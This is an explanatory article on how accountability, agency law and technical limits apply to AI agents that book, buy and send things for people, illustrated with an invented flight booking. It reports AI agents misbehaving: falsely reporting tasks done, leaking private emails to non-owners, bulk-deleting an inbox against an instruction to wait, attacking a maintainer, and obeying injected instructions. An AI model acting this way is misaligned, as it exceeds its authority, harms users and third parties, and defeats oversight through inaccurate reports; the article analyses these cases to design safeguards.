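# Accountability mechanisms for AI agents that act on behalf of people and institutions

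## What accountability means when software acts for someone

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes a goal from a person or organisation, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out through tools and accounts. Agents buy goods, book travel, send messages and change records in other people's names, often with nobody watching each step. Accountability means that somebody must explain those acts afterwards to a person or body that can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. The idea predates computing, and much of its current vocabulary comes from the study of ministers, agencies and civil servants. It is awkward to apply to software, because a program cannot answer for its acts in any sense that a court or an injured customer would recognise.

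### The AI agent and the parties around it

An AI agent can carry out a task itself, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to act on. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with three added resources: planning, memory and tool use. Planning splits a large goal into smaller tasks. Memory, often an external database, stores what the agent will need later. Tool use lets the agent call other software to query a search engine, read a company's files or submit a user's credentials to make a payment. An agent could in principle organise a user's overseas holiday by comparing destinations against a budget, planning the route, booking flights and rooms, and arranging the visa.

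In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser. According to Kolt, no agent could yet manage that whole holiday unaided. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's article for businesses, describes agents that run in the background for hours with no human watching. To be useful, these agents need credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details.

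Agents raise questions of accountability because they change things outside the conversation, for example by editing a file, submitting a form or altering a booking. The model acts through surrounding software that Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call the "harness". This software manages credentials, limits which tools the model can call, determines whether a command runs and keeps the log. If the model proposes a purchase, the harness executes it or blocks it. So the reason an agent did something may lie with whoever set up the harness, and that can be a different company from the one that trained the model.

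An agent's actions can involve several parties. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The provider offers the agent as a product or service. The model developer trained the underlying language model and is sometimes also the provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own operations or offers it to its customers. A third party is anyone affected by an action they did not delegate, such as a seller, a website operator or a colleague.

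One company can hold more than one of these roles. When an airline's AI service agent rebooks a passenger, the airline is both deployer and user, since the agent acts for the airline. The passenger is a third party, even if the exchange feels like personal service. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also counts as a user any AI system that calls on another agent. For accountability, this only means tracing the request back to the person or organisation that started the chain.

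### An invented booking

In this invented example, Maya tells a travel agent program to book a flight for at most $600. A suitable $600 flight is available, but the program buys an $840 non-refundable ticket from a seller that pays the program's provider an $80 commission. It also cancels a colleague's seat in a shared booking.

Maya is the user. The seller, who gained a sale, and the colleague, who lost a seat, are both third parties. There is no deployer, though Maya's employer would be one if it had supplied the program to its staff. The commission may have influenced the program's choice, or the program may have misread the limit or never retrieved the cheaper flight. In each case Maya is $240 over her limit, and she cannot tell from the ticket which of these happened.

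### Actor and forum

Much of the writing on AI accountability starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, developed for the institutions of the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

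The obligation to give an account excludes publicity that the actor puts out voluntarily. The forum has to be a specific person or body, so a statement to the world at large does not count. The forum must also be able to dispute what it hears. Scholars have argued over whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens keeps them because, he argues, an account without the possibility of consequences is just volunteered information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get people redress. Bad publicity and a veto both count as consequences.

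Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the whole mechanism of accountability in clause 61 of Magna Carta. Twenty-five barons formed the forum that held the king to account. Four of them could take a grievance to him and claim redress, and armed force backed the claim.

Software that acts for someone is not itself the accountable actor, although *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that users increasingly treat AI systems as accountable persons. Nobody can sue a program, punish it or bring it to remorse, as *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out. Bovens expressly allows organisations to be actors, though they are not human beings either. A company, unlike a program, has assets to lose and officers who can appear before a court, because the law gave it that standing. Nguyen and colleagues draw a comparison with company directors. Expertise alone makes nobody a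 director, since the office exists only through rules that create and confer it.

American law has given programs nothing comparable. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else and owes them duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, one that can be neither principal nor agent. Kolt observes that the passage includes the words "at present". The law could change, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two options that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh have described. Lawmakers could tie each AI agent to a legally responsible human, or they could give it legal personhood and assets from which to pay judgments. Somebody would presumably have to provide those assets, so there would still be a person or an organisation behind the software even if it had legal personhood.

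Software might play a more modest part. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) examines what programs would need in order to give accounts, demand them from others and use the process to improve their own functioning. A program can supply material for an account, such as a log or a stated reason. The closest thing to a consequence it can face is a correction to its code or model. Kun regards such updates as the purpose of accountability, since looking back is meant to improve later conduct. Still, someone has to decide on the update, pay for it and answer for it if it is never made.

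When no such person can be found, there is no one to hold accountable. Nguyen and colleagues analysed an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. An agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project after the maintainer rejected its proposed code change. The agent used a constructed human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability in configurations of this kind. But they accept that the configuration can change, and one obvious change would be to give every agent a traceable operator. Their analysis of this case relied on three public documents, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

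In Maya's case the natural actor is the provider, which offers the program and takes the commission. The model developer may have contributed too, if the model disregarded a plain spending limit. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, which also arises when many officials handle a policy before it is carried out. One of his solutions is to hold the whole organisation to account, so that outsiders don't have to work out who inside it was at fault. By extension, Maya would go to the provider, and the provider would take up any defect with the model developer. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of Archive360, similarly argues that a business that deploys an agent in its own systems cannot afterwards shift the blame to the supplier.

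Maya also has something to explain to her colleague, because she sent the program into the shared booking. That makes her a forum towards the provider and, arguably, an actor towards the colleague. Bovens finds this double role throughout the chain of parliamentary government, where a minister calls civil servants to account and then answers to parliament.

The forum need not be the person who delegated. A court or a consumer regulator can also judge the booking. Different forums would ask different questions. Maya would ask why the program passed over a $600 flight, the colleague would ask who had authority over the seat, and a regulator might ask whether the provider had disclosed the commission. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Forums also differ in power. Maya can complain to the provider and switch to another, which probably counts as a consequence on Bovens's broad reading,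 though a weak one if rival programs also take commissions.

### Responsibility, liability, control and transparency

By 2007 the word accountability had come to resemble, in Bovens's phrase, "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His later article *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for people and organisations that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism by which a forum can call an actor to account. The mechanism is the useful sense here, and it differs from four other ideas that are often called accountability.

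Responsibility means having a task or an outcome to look after, whether or not anyone asks about it. Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at Basware, told ITPro that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design. The executive is accountable for it only if someone, such as a board or an auditor, can demand an explanation and act if it is inadequate.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline denied responsibility, in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts the case and notes that the ruling, from a small-claims tribunal, applies only to the parties.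 Liability is one consequence that can follow when someone explains their conduct, but a company may also settle a claim without explaining anything.

Control covers every means of directing conduct, including orders and incentives set in advance. If Maya's card issuer had declined any charge above $600, it would have controlled the program without anyone having to justify anything. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several.

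Transparency makes information available but doesn't require any particular body to examine it. Shi and DiFranzo checked 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or records of the agent's actions, while only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. One person did the main coding of the documents, and the count covers only what is public, so it may miss companies' internal complaint procedures. It still suggests that good records can easily be mistaken for accountability.

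### The principal-agent problem

Economists use the word "agent" more loosely than lawyers do, for almost anyone who acts on another's behalf, and call the person relying on the agent the "principal". The principal-agent problem arises when the two have different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not, such as which tickets were available. Hidden action is what the agent does that the principal cannot observe, such as how hard the agent searched.

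Rutherford, Springer and Yavas found in 2005 that estate agents sold their own houses for about 4.5% more than their clients' houses. An agent who keeps only a small share of the price has little reason to hold out for a better offer, and the client can't easily notice.

Maya's booking has the same ingredients. She wants a suitable flight within $600, while the provider earns $80 if she gets the more expensive one. She did not see the list of offers or watch the selection. Because the software itself earns nothing, there are two separate gaps. The first is an ordinary conflict of commercial interest between Maya and the provider, carried out through a program. The second is the difference between what Maya asked for and what the program in effect pursued, which could arise even if the provider took no commission. Kolt uses the economic theory to describe this second gap as an alignment problem,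 the difficulty of building agents that pursue their goals reliably and safely, but doubts that the usual remedies, such as financial rewards, will work on software.

Accountability addresses part of the problem. As Kun notes, a forum often needs the cooperation of the party that carried out a delegated task to get detailed information about it. An obligation to explain reveals some of what was hidden, and the prospect of consequences gives the provider a reason to care about Maya's interest. But the colleague is nobody's principal here. The economic model covers the $840 and the $80 but doesn't naturally cover the cancelled seat. Bovens's forum, by contrast, can be anyone with standing to demand an explanation.

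### The parts of an accountability arrangement

Such an arrangement needs seven parts, which Maya's example illustrates. The *mandate* is what Maya authorised and its limits, here one flight at no more than $600, with no permission to change or cancel anyone else's seat. *Identity* lets the seller establish which program is buying and that it is buying for Maya. The *record* preserves her instruction, the offers the program retrieved, the purchase and the cancellation, so that someone can later find out whether the $600 flight was among the offers. *Checks* pause or block an act before it takes effect, which for a non-refundable ticket means before payment. *Standards of conduct* are the rules for judging the act, for instance that a commission must not decide which ticket Maya gets and that the colleague's interests count too. *Remedy* gives Maya and the colleague a way to challenge what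 happened and have the harm repaired. *Outside supervision* lets a regulator or an independent auditor examine the provider across many bookings, which might reveal a pattern that no single customer could see.

Shi and DiFranzo cover similar ground by following a single act through permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation, and asking whether the stages stay connected. This focus on one act makes it easier to miss a standing commission deal between seller and provider, but checking the connections is valuable. A provider might keep a flawless record of Maya's booking and run a competent complaints desk, and the colleague could still arrive at the airport without a seat, unaware that a program had cancelled it and with no reference number to give anyone.

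## Why delegating to AI agents creates a need for accountability

People have long handed tasks to brokers, lawyers and employees they could not watch, and this works partly because those people have something to lose. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a legal agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight and spends $150. If the overspend exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. In another example, a legal agent buys goods for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. This breaches the duty to put the principal's interests first, known as the duty of loyalty, and the principal can reclaim the profit. Outside court, the principal can dismiss the agent, a licensing body can stop the agent from practising, and other clients may hear about the misconduct.

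Kolt draws on legal scholars who see deterrence as the core of such duties. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared them with the law on bank robbery, which threatens robbers with punishment so that nobody has to search every customer. Supervision is expensive, and the threat of later penalties replaces some of it.

### How large a penalty has to be

A simplified model shows what the threat requires. If someone weighs only money, misconduct stops paying when:

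*chance of detection × penalty > gain*

Suppose the $80 commission did decide which ticket Maya got. If one such booking in ten is detected, the penalty must exceed $800 to make the practice unprofitable. If only one in 1,000 is detected, the penalty must exceed $80,000. These figures, like the booking, are invented, but they show why a refund alone is not a deterrent when few cases are detected. The provider earns $80 on each booking. If it repays Maya's $240 overspend whenever she catches it, it expects to lose $24 per booking at the higher detection rate and 24 cents at the lower one.

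A court is unlikely to order an $80,000 penalty over an $80 commission, so raising the chance of detection is usually more practical. Raising it from one in 1,000 to one in ten cuts the penalty needed for deterrence from $80,000 to $800.

Penalties don't work on the program itself, because it has no savings, career or freedom to lose. Kolt cites Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that robots maximise whatever people program them to maximise, which may not include money. Developers could perhaps build an agent that valued its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out that this would create the same conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. An agent built to value its freedom might resist being shut down.

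The inequality therefore has to apply to the companies behind the agent, which do have revenue and reputations. Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this incentive. Riedl and Desai recount that eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system for dealing with counterfeit goods, though no law required it, and that this helped it win a lawsuit brought by Tiffany. One case about counterfeits proves little about AI agents, but the companies behind them have the same incentive.

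Scale also changes the penalty needed to deter steering. A provider that steers 10,000 bookings earns $800,000. If one in 1,000 is detected, about ten customers complain, and refunding them costs the provider $2,400. If a regulator examines all 10,000 bookings after the first complaint, the provider is almost certain to be caught, and a penalty slightly above $800,000 is enough to deter it. That is about $80 a booking, instead of the $80,000 a booking needed when only the detected ones are penalized.

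This model applies most easily to deliberate steering. Kolt observes that human agents usually cause trouble through bad motives, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence. If Maya's program misread her limit, nobody set out to profit, but the inequality can still apply because the provider may have saved money by skipping a test or leaving out a payment check. Somebody then has to discover the error and connect it to that decision, which is harder than finding a commission in the accounts.

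### Kolt's four problems

Kolt identifies four problems that AI agents share with human ones: information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation to subagents.

Information asymmetry exists before a task begins. An employer knows less about a candidate's abilities than the candidate does, and a user may have no good way to tell whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business job. The asymmetry continues after the work is finished, because a goal that is hard to measure in advance is usually hard to check afterwards. Agency law requires an agent to tell the principal material facts that the agent knows or should know. This duty is difficult to apply to software because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that accurately.

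Incomplete instructions can leave it unclear what an agent has authority to do. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to approach or what kinds of marketing are acceptable. With access to accounts and payment details, the agent can do far more than the user had in mind. A legal agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably mean them, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to stay uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. But answering each question takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

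The duty of loyalty covers conduct that the principal's instructions don't address. Nobody can list every way an agent might exploit gaps in those instructions, so the law forbids a legal agent to take secret benefits, assist the other side in a transaction, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence of AI agents pursuing anything like self-interest. But profit-making companies build the most advanced agents, and users may not realise when those companies' interests conflict with their own.

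Delegation to subagents makes the other difficulties worse. A legal agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create other agents to help with a task. If Maya's program had passed the seat changes to a second program, it would be unclear whether the second program should report to Maya or to the first program. Anyone trying to stop the job would also have to find every agent working on it.

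Closer monitoring is the obvious response to all four, but it has limits. Kolt, citing Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, notes that it is circular to ask people to monitor systems built to outperform people. Other AI agents could monitor fast enough, but they can fail in the same ways, and people may come to rely on them too much. Even good monitoring only identifies misconduct, so someone still has to impose a consequence.

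### Can software fill the role of a legal agent?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that it cannot. They base this on three claims.

Agency law pairs one principal with one agent, but the model developer, the company that hosts the model, the builder of the harness and the suppliers of tools all shape what an AI agent does. The user adds a prompt and sees little of what the others contribute. Outsiders can also influence the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. According to Cheong and colleagues, none of these parties individually fits the legal role of agent, and the user has no contract with most of them.

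Delegating to AI agents differs less from delegating to people than it first appears, because people also delegate to firms that employ staff and hire subcontractors. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the law still treats each link in the chain as a relationship between two parties. Responsibility can be assigned when control is divided, but it is hard to prove which party's decision caused the harm, and this weakens the first term of the deterrence inequality.

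They then go through the duties of a legal agent:

- **Loyalty.** Training and hidden instructions can build the provider's interests into the agent. In experiments that Cheong and colleagues cite, most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. An agent can also end up serving a stranger, because it has no reliable way to distinguish its user's words from other text it reads.
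- **Disclosure.** Models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and the reasoning they write out need not match how they reached a result. They cannot forecast costs well either. One study found that repeated runs of the same model on the same coding task could differ thirtyfold in tokens, the units of text for which users typically pay.
- **Care.** Courts judge a surgeon or broker against what a competent colleague would have done. Licensing, professional codes and past cases supply that standard, and AI agents have no equivalent. Benchmarks rank models without establishing what counts as acceptable conduct.
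- **Obedience.** A legal agent must follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones. AI agents miss constraints, particularly when there are several or the exchange is long, and people can get around the safeguards meant to make them refuse.

Their remaining objection is about enforcement. Penalties do not deter software, the cause of a failure is hard to trace along the supply chain, and they doubt that the rule making employers liable for their employees' wrongs applies straightforwardly to AI agents. They would place liability with whoever can best manage the risk, and do not conclude that providers should escape it.

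Riedl and Desai accept that software cannot be penalized, and they warn against equating it with a human agent. They instead use agency law as a guide to what companies should build. Developers already face the problem of incomplete instructions, which agency law also addresses, and they train models to be helpful, honest and harmless partly to fill the gaps. Riedl and Desai want that training to also teach models to be loyal to the user and to tell third parties whom they represent. They expect courts to take a favorable view of companies that adopt such practices early.

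These positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cheong and colleagues themselves observe that a duty applied to software becomes a design specification that the provider or user must work out in advance. Agency law can supply much of that specification, even if a program cannot owe the duty.

They differ more over how much existing safeguards achieve. Riedl and Desai point out that sellers' systems verify identity and ability to pay, and that a bank can often reverse a purchase when an agent exceeded its authority. A reversal might well get Maya her money back, but these safeguards would not have stopped an $840 charge within her credit limit, and they do nothing for a colleague who lost a seat when no payment was involved. Riedl and Desai also wrote in 2025 that training made it increasingly unlikely that an agent given a harmless goal would carry out a plan that overtly hurt the user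 or others, but the evidence from 2026 is less reassuring.

### How agents have behaved

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents in a live laboratory for two weeks and had twenty AI researchers interact with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The agents ran on the open-source system OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an isolated virtual machine, lasting memory, email and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions.

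The study documents eleven failures. Cheong and colleagues recount that one agent disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after someone other than its owner described a request as urgent. An impostor obtained administrator access just by using a false display name in a new chat channel. An agent that was asked to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting email disabled its entire email client, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

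The false reports matter most for accountability because they make failures less likely to be detected. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names when it had removed them from a memory file but not from the text of the running session. An owner who relied on the agent's report would have had no reason to investigate.

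Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, and a single success is enough to show that one exists, so their cases do not show how often agents fail. The agents had unusually wide permissions and faced people trying to break them, and software bugs often kept scheduled tasks from running. In five other cases, the attacks failed, including an attempt to get help with forging email. Still, the study shows that agents using models that were strong at the time can fail in these ways in a setting with real email and several people giving instructions.

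Agents are also unreliable when nobody is attacking them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures (Cheong and colleagues cite a smaller, 14-model version). The measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and the frequency and severity of harmful violations. For example, rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan" should not change whether the agent succeeds.

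Their measure of consistent outcomes shows why average accuracy is not enough. They run each task several times and compute (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all ten runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all ten, since a user can learn not to give it that task. Nine successes in ten score 0.64. Five in ten score 0, because the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The final score is the average over all tasks.

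Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. This weakens the assumption that a more capable agent needs correspondingly less checking. They exclude safety from the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average score. The study uses only two benchmarks, which cannot represent all the work that people delegate, and it leaves out deliberate attacks.

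A widely reported incident in February 2026 illustrates one of these failures. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. When Yue connected her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages.

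Willison (2026) describes screenshots in which the agent ran commands to delete mail in bulk while Yue asked what was going on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. TechBriefly says the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but Goldman says it deleted the entire inbox. All these accounts are based on Yue's own posts.

Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the deletions to the agent software compressing older text, which removed Yue's instruction to wait. Agent software does this when a session grows too long, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Yue's instruction existed only as a sentence in the agent's working text. If the software itself had blocked any deletion she hadn't approved, losing that sentence would not have mattered.

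IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards produced an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. An employee who broke that promise would risk losing a job and a reputation, but the software had neither to lose. There was also no obvious provider to pursue, because people run OpenClaw on their own devices. Yue, who called it a "rookie mistake", had set up the agent and suffered the loss herself, so penalizing her would have achieved nothing. If a correspondent had lost something important, Yue would have been the natural person to answer for it.

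### Following one act from permission to challenge

Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people supervise an agent less, the work of checking it moves into the harness and the organisation around it. Their seven-stage path shows where that work has to go, and Yue's inbox illustrates each stage.

*Permission* is the authority Yue gave, which covered suggestions only. The *action* is the command that deleted the mail. The *trace* is the evidence linking that command to her request. A *checkpoint* is a pause before the deletion, when she could still refuse. *Validation* is a check by something separate enough from the acting model and able to stop the command. *Recovery* means retrieving the messages or otherwise compensating for the loss. *Contestation* lets Yue, or someone whose message disappeared, challenge the deletion and have it reviewed.

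Breaks between the stages are easy to miss. For example, a system may pause before deleting files but not before sending messages. Shi and DiFranzo would put the strongest checks before actions that are serious and hard to reverse. They do not want seven approval prompts for every task, because people soon start clicking through them.

Their audit of 63 public documents tests how much of this path outsiders can examine. It covers 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. The main results were:

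| What a reader can find out | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear or absent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| What monitoring or records exist | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Where the checkpoints fall | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Whether the validator is independent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| How someone can undo or repair an act | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| How someone can challenge an act | 1 | 28 | 34 |

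One further document fell outside the question for checkpoints, validators and recovery. The large "partly visible" column matters as much as the small numbers beside it, because many documents mention human review without explaining when it happens, or validation without identifying what evidence the checker sees. Under Shi and DiFranzo's fairly strict rules, running the same model again did not automatically count as independent validation, and retrying a failed task did not count as recovery. The only clear route for challenging a decision came from a general work on designing contestable AI, which did not describe a working agent.

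These counts come from 63 documents that are not representative of agents in use, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that revealed enough about an agent's workings to code. Most are research papers, whose writers have little reason to describe a complaints process. The other 17 documents showed the same broad pattern, but they are a small group. The border between "partly visible" and "unclear" is especially uncertain because one person did the main coding.

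A control that is clearly documented in public may still fail when someone needs it. Shi and DiFranzo propose following particular kinds of acts in deployed systems to see whether a documented control operates and whether it changes the outcome.

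## Setting and withdrawing the agent's authority

A mandate begins as an ordinary request, such as Maya's for one flight at no more than $600. People have to work out what the request permits and turn it into limits that hold even when the program misinterprets the request. Lawyers have long had categories for what a request permits, but these apply to software only by analogy, because American law treats a program as an instrument, not a legal agent. In an analysis published on Mondaq in June 2026, a law firm nonetheless expects courts to use these categories.

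### What the law would make of the $840 ticket

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent has *actual authority* for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. A human travel agent would not have had actual authority to buy the $840 ticket, because Maya set a ceiling of $600 and the agent could not reasonably have believed that she wanted to pay more. A program that misread the ceiling would probably lack authority too, although it is unclear what "belief" means for software.

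*Implied authority* is the part of actual authority that nobody spells out. It covers acts necessary or incidental to the task. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. Maya's program could likewise enter her passport number and accept the airline's usual conditions. It could not spend $240 above a stated limit. It also could not cancel another person's seat, because buying one ticket does not require that and Maya may have had no right to do it herself.

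*Apparent authority* exists when something the principal did leads a third party to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for the principal. Maya connected her card and her travel account to the program, and the seller never saw the $600 limit. The seller could therefore argue that the purchase binds her even though the program broke her instructions. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a similar problem, in which a business's chatbot offered a discount it had no authority to give. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the discount code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, leaving open whether the customer had been entitled to rely on the chatbot.

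*Ratification* means approving an unauthorised act afterwards, which gives it the same effect as an authorised one. If Maya sees the price and takes the flight anyway, the seller can say that she ratified the purchase. Whether she did depends partly on what she knew. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) summarises a case about an unlawful marketing text message. Four of the five defendants could not have ratified the message, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth had an agency relationship with the sender but was not liable, because it did not know of the violation and had no reason to investigate. By the same reasoning, Maya could not ratify the cancellation of a seat without knowing about it.

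With a human travel agent, Maya might have to honour the ticket and could then recover the excess from the agent, who had a duty to stay within actual authority. The program owes her no such duty, so she would need a claim against its provider. According to the June analysis from Mondaq, these consumer questions are unsettled, and the answer will probably depend on how much authority the consumer delegated, what the setup led sellers to believe, and which disclosures and confirmations the program included. The provider designs much of this, so it partly determines Maya's legal position. A seller that had received a signed statement of her $600 limit could hardly claim it reasonably believed the program was allowed to spend $840.

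### Why instructions leave gaps

Maya did not mention airports, luggage or overnight layovers, and she would not have thought to mention the shared booking. Some gaps are impossible to close in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, because the agent discovers resources and chooses tools as results come in. Business users leave even more unspecified. An August 2026 article on Mondaq about agents that control payment wallets lists typical instructions such as "Reduce expenses" and "Maximize yield". An agent told to cut transaction costs might route payments through intermediaries that get the company into trouble with regulators.

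Under the Restatement's rule for interpreting such instructions, reproduced in Open Casebook, the principal's meaning governs if the agent knows it. Otherwise the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal. An agent hired to buy first-edition books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that also sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In 2018, a court similarly held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form. Each time a shopping agent clicks "accept" on a seller's terms, the same question arises of whether its authority to buy covers those terms.

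People usually manage this because they share the principal's context and face consequences for bad guesses. For software, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) relies partly on the API, the fixed set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. If the airline's API had no request for cancelling a colleague's seat, Maya's program could not have misjudged whether to send it. But the airline presumably offers that request because other customers need it, so somebody still has to decide who may use it.

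### Limits that a system can enforce

Some limits don't depend on the model's judgement, because ordinary code outside the model can check them. Maya's booking shows what the main ones achieve:

| Limit | A rule for Maya's trip | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tools | Create a booking, but never change an existing one | The cancelled seat | The $840 ticket |
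| Amount | At most $600, fees included | The $840 ticket | A $600 ticket when a $450 one would do |
| Time | No purchase after Friday at 6 p.m. | A ticket for a trip she has already arranged another way | Any mistake before Friday |
| Counterparties | Buy only from sellers on her list | A purchase from an unknown seller | A listed seller that pays a commission |
| Consent | Ask before buying anything non-refundable | A purchase she would have refused | A purchase she approves without reading |

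Security engineers set such limits by the principle of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the permissions its task needs. This is difficult to apply to an agent because the permissions it needs depend on how it decides to do the task. Suppose Maya's program plans to free space in the shared booking and rebook everybody together. That plan requires permission to cancel the colleague's seat, so a system that grants only what the plan requires will grant it. A plan to buy Maya a separate ticket would not need that permission.

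Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies

*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

where *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* needs and *G* is the set that the user has granted. If several plans qualify, the agent should compare how much access and disclosure each involves, along with cost and effort. If none does, it can request a specific extension, offer a more modest result or ask what the user wants. The comparison isn't always clear-cut. One plan might read sensitive files on the user's own computer while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and people can reasonably disagree about which is less intrusive.

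### From a sentence to a rule

Before Maya's sentence can stop anything, software turns it into a structured rule, the rule becomes a credential that the program presents to other services, and each service checks the program's request against that credential. Errors can occur at any step.

The simplest error is misreading what the user meant. For example, "at most $600" might or might not include baggage fees. If the user sees the structured rule before work starts, she can correct it, and if her original words are kept, an investigator can later compare them with the rule. Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent was never turned into a structured rule.

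A correct rule can still lose its content on the way to the service that should enforce it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. It then issues a credential that says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and will deliver anything to anyone, including Bob. To prevent this, every effect that the credentials and checks make possible has to lie within what the user approved:

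*effects that the controls allow* ⊆ *effects that the user approved*

Software can automatically verify that an agent follows a rule if the rule and each tool's effects are described in a sufficiently simple formal language and the agent cannot bypass the checks. The tool descriptions can become outdated. If an update makes a tool forward data to an outside company, the old description will be wrong even though the tool's name and inputs have not changed.

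An agent can also use a valid permission for something its user didn't authorize. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Alice, and the agent reads a document containing a request to copy Bob. The agent may have technical permission to email Bob, but the document's writer has no authority to add a recipient. Security researchers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that outsiders trick into misusing its valid permissions. By contrast, the agent may properly get Alice's address from a trusted directory, because the address only fills in a detail of something the user has already allowed.

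Actions that are each within an agent's authority can together exceed what the user authorised. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that hands the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user receives two items. A single agent can cause the same problem if it repeats an order after a timeout when the first order had gone through. The remedy is a shared count, which an agent checks and updates in one indivisible step to reserve the item before buying. Shops can also recognise a repeated order by a fixed reference number. Agents make this older technique less reliable because, after a timeout, they may change the order, split it or switch to another tool, and the new request may not carry the same number.

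### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as a common way to show that a user authorised an agent's purchase. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login.

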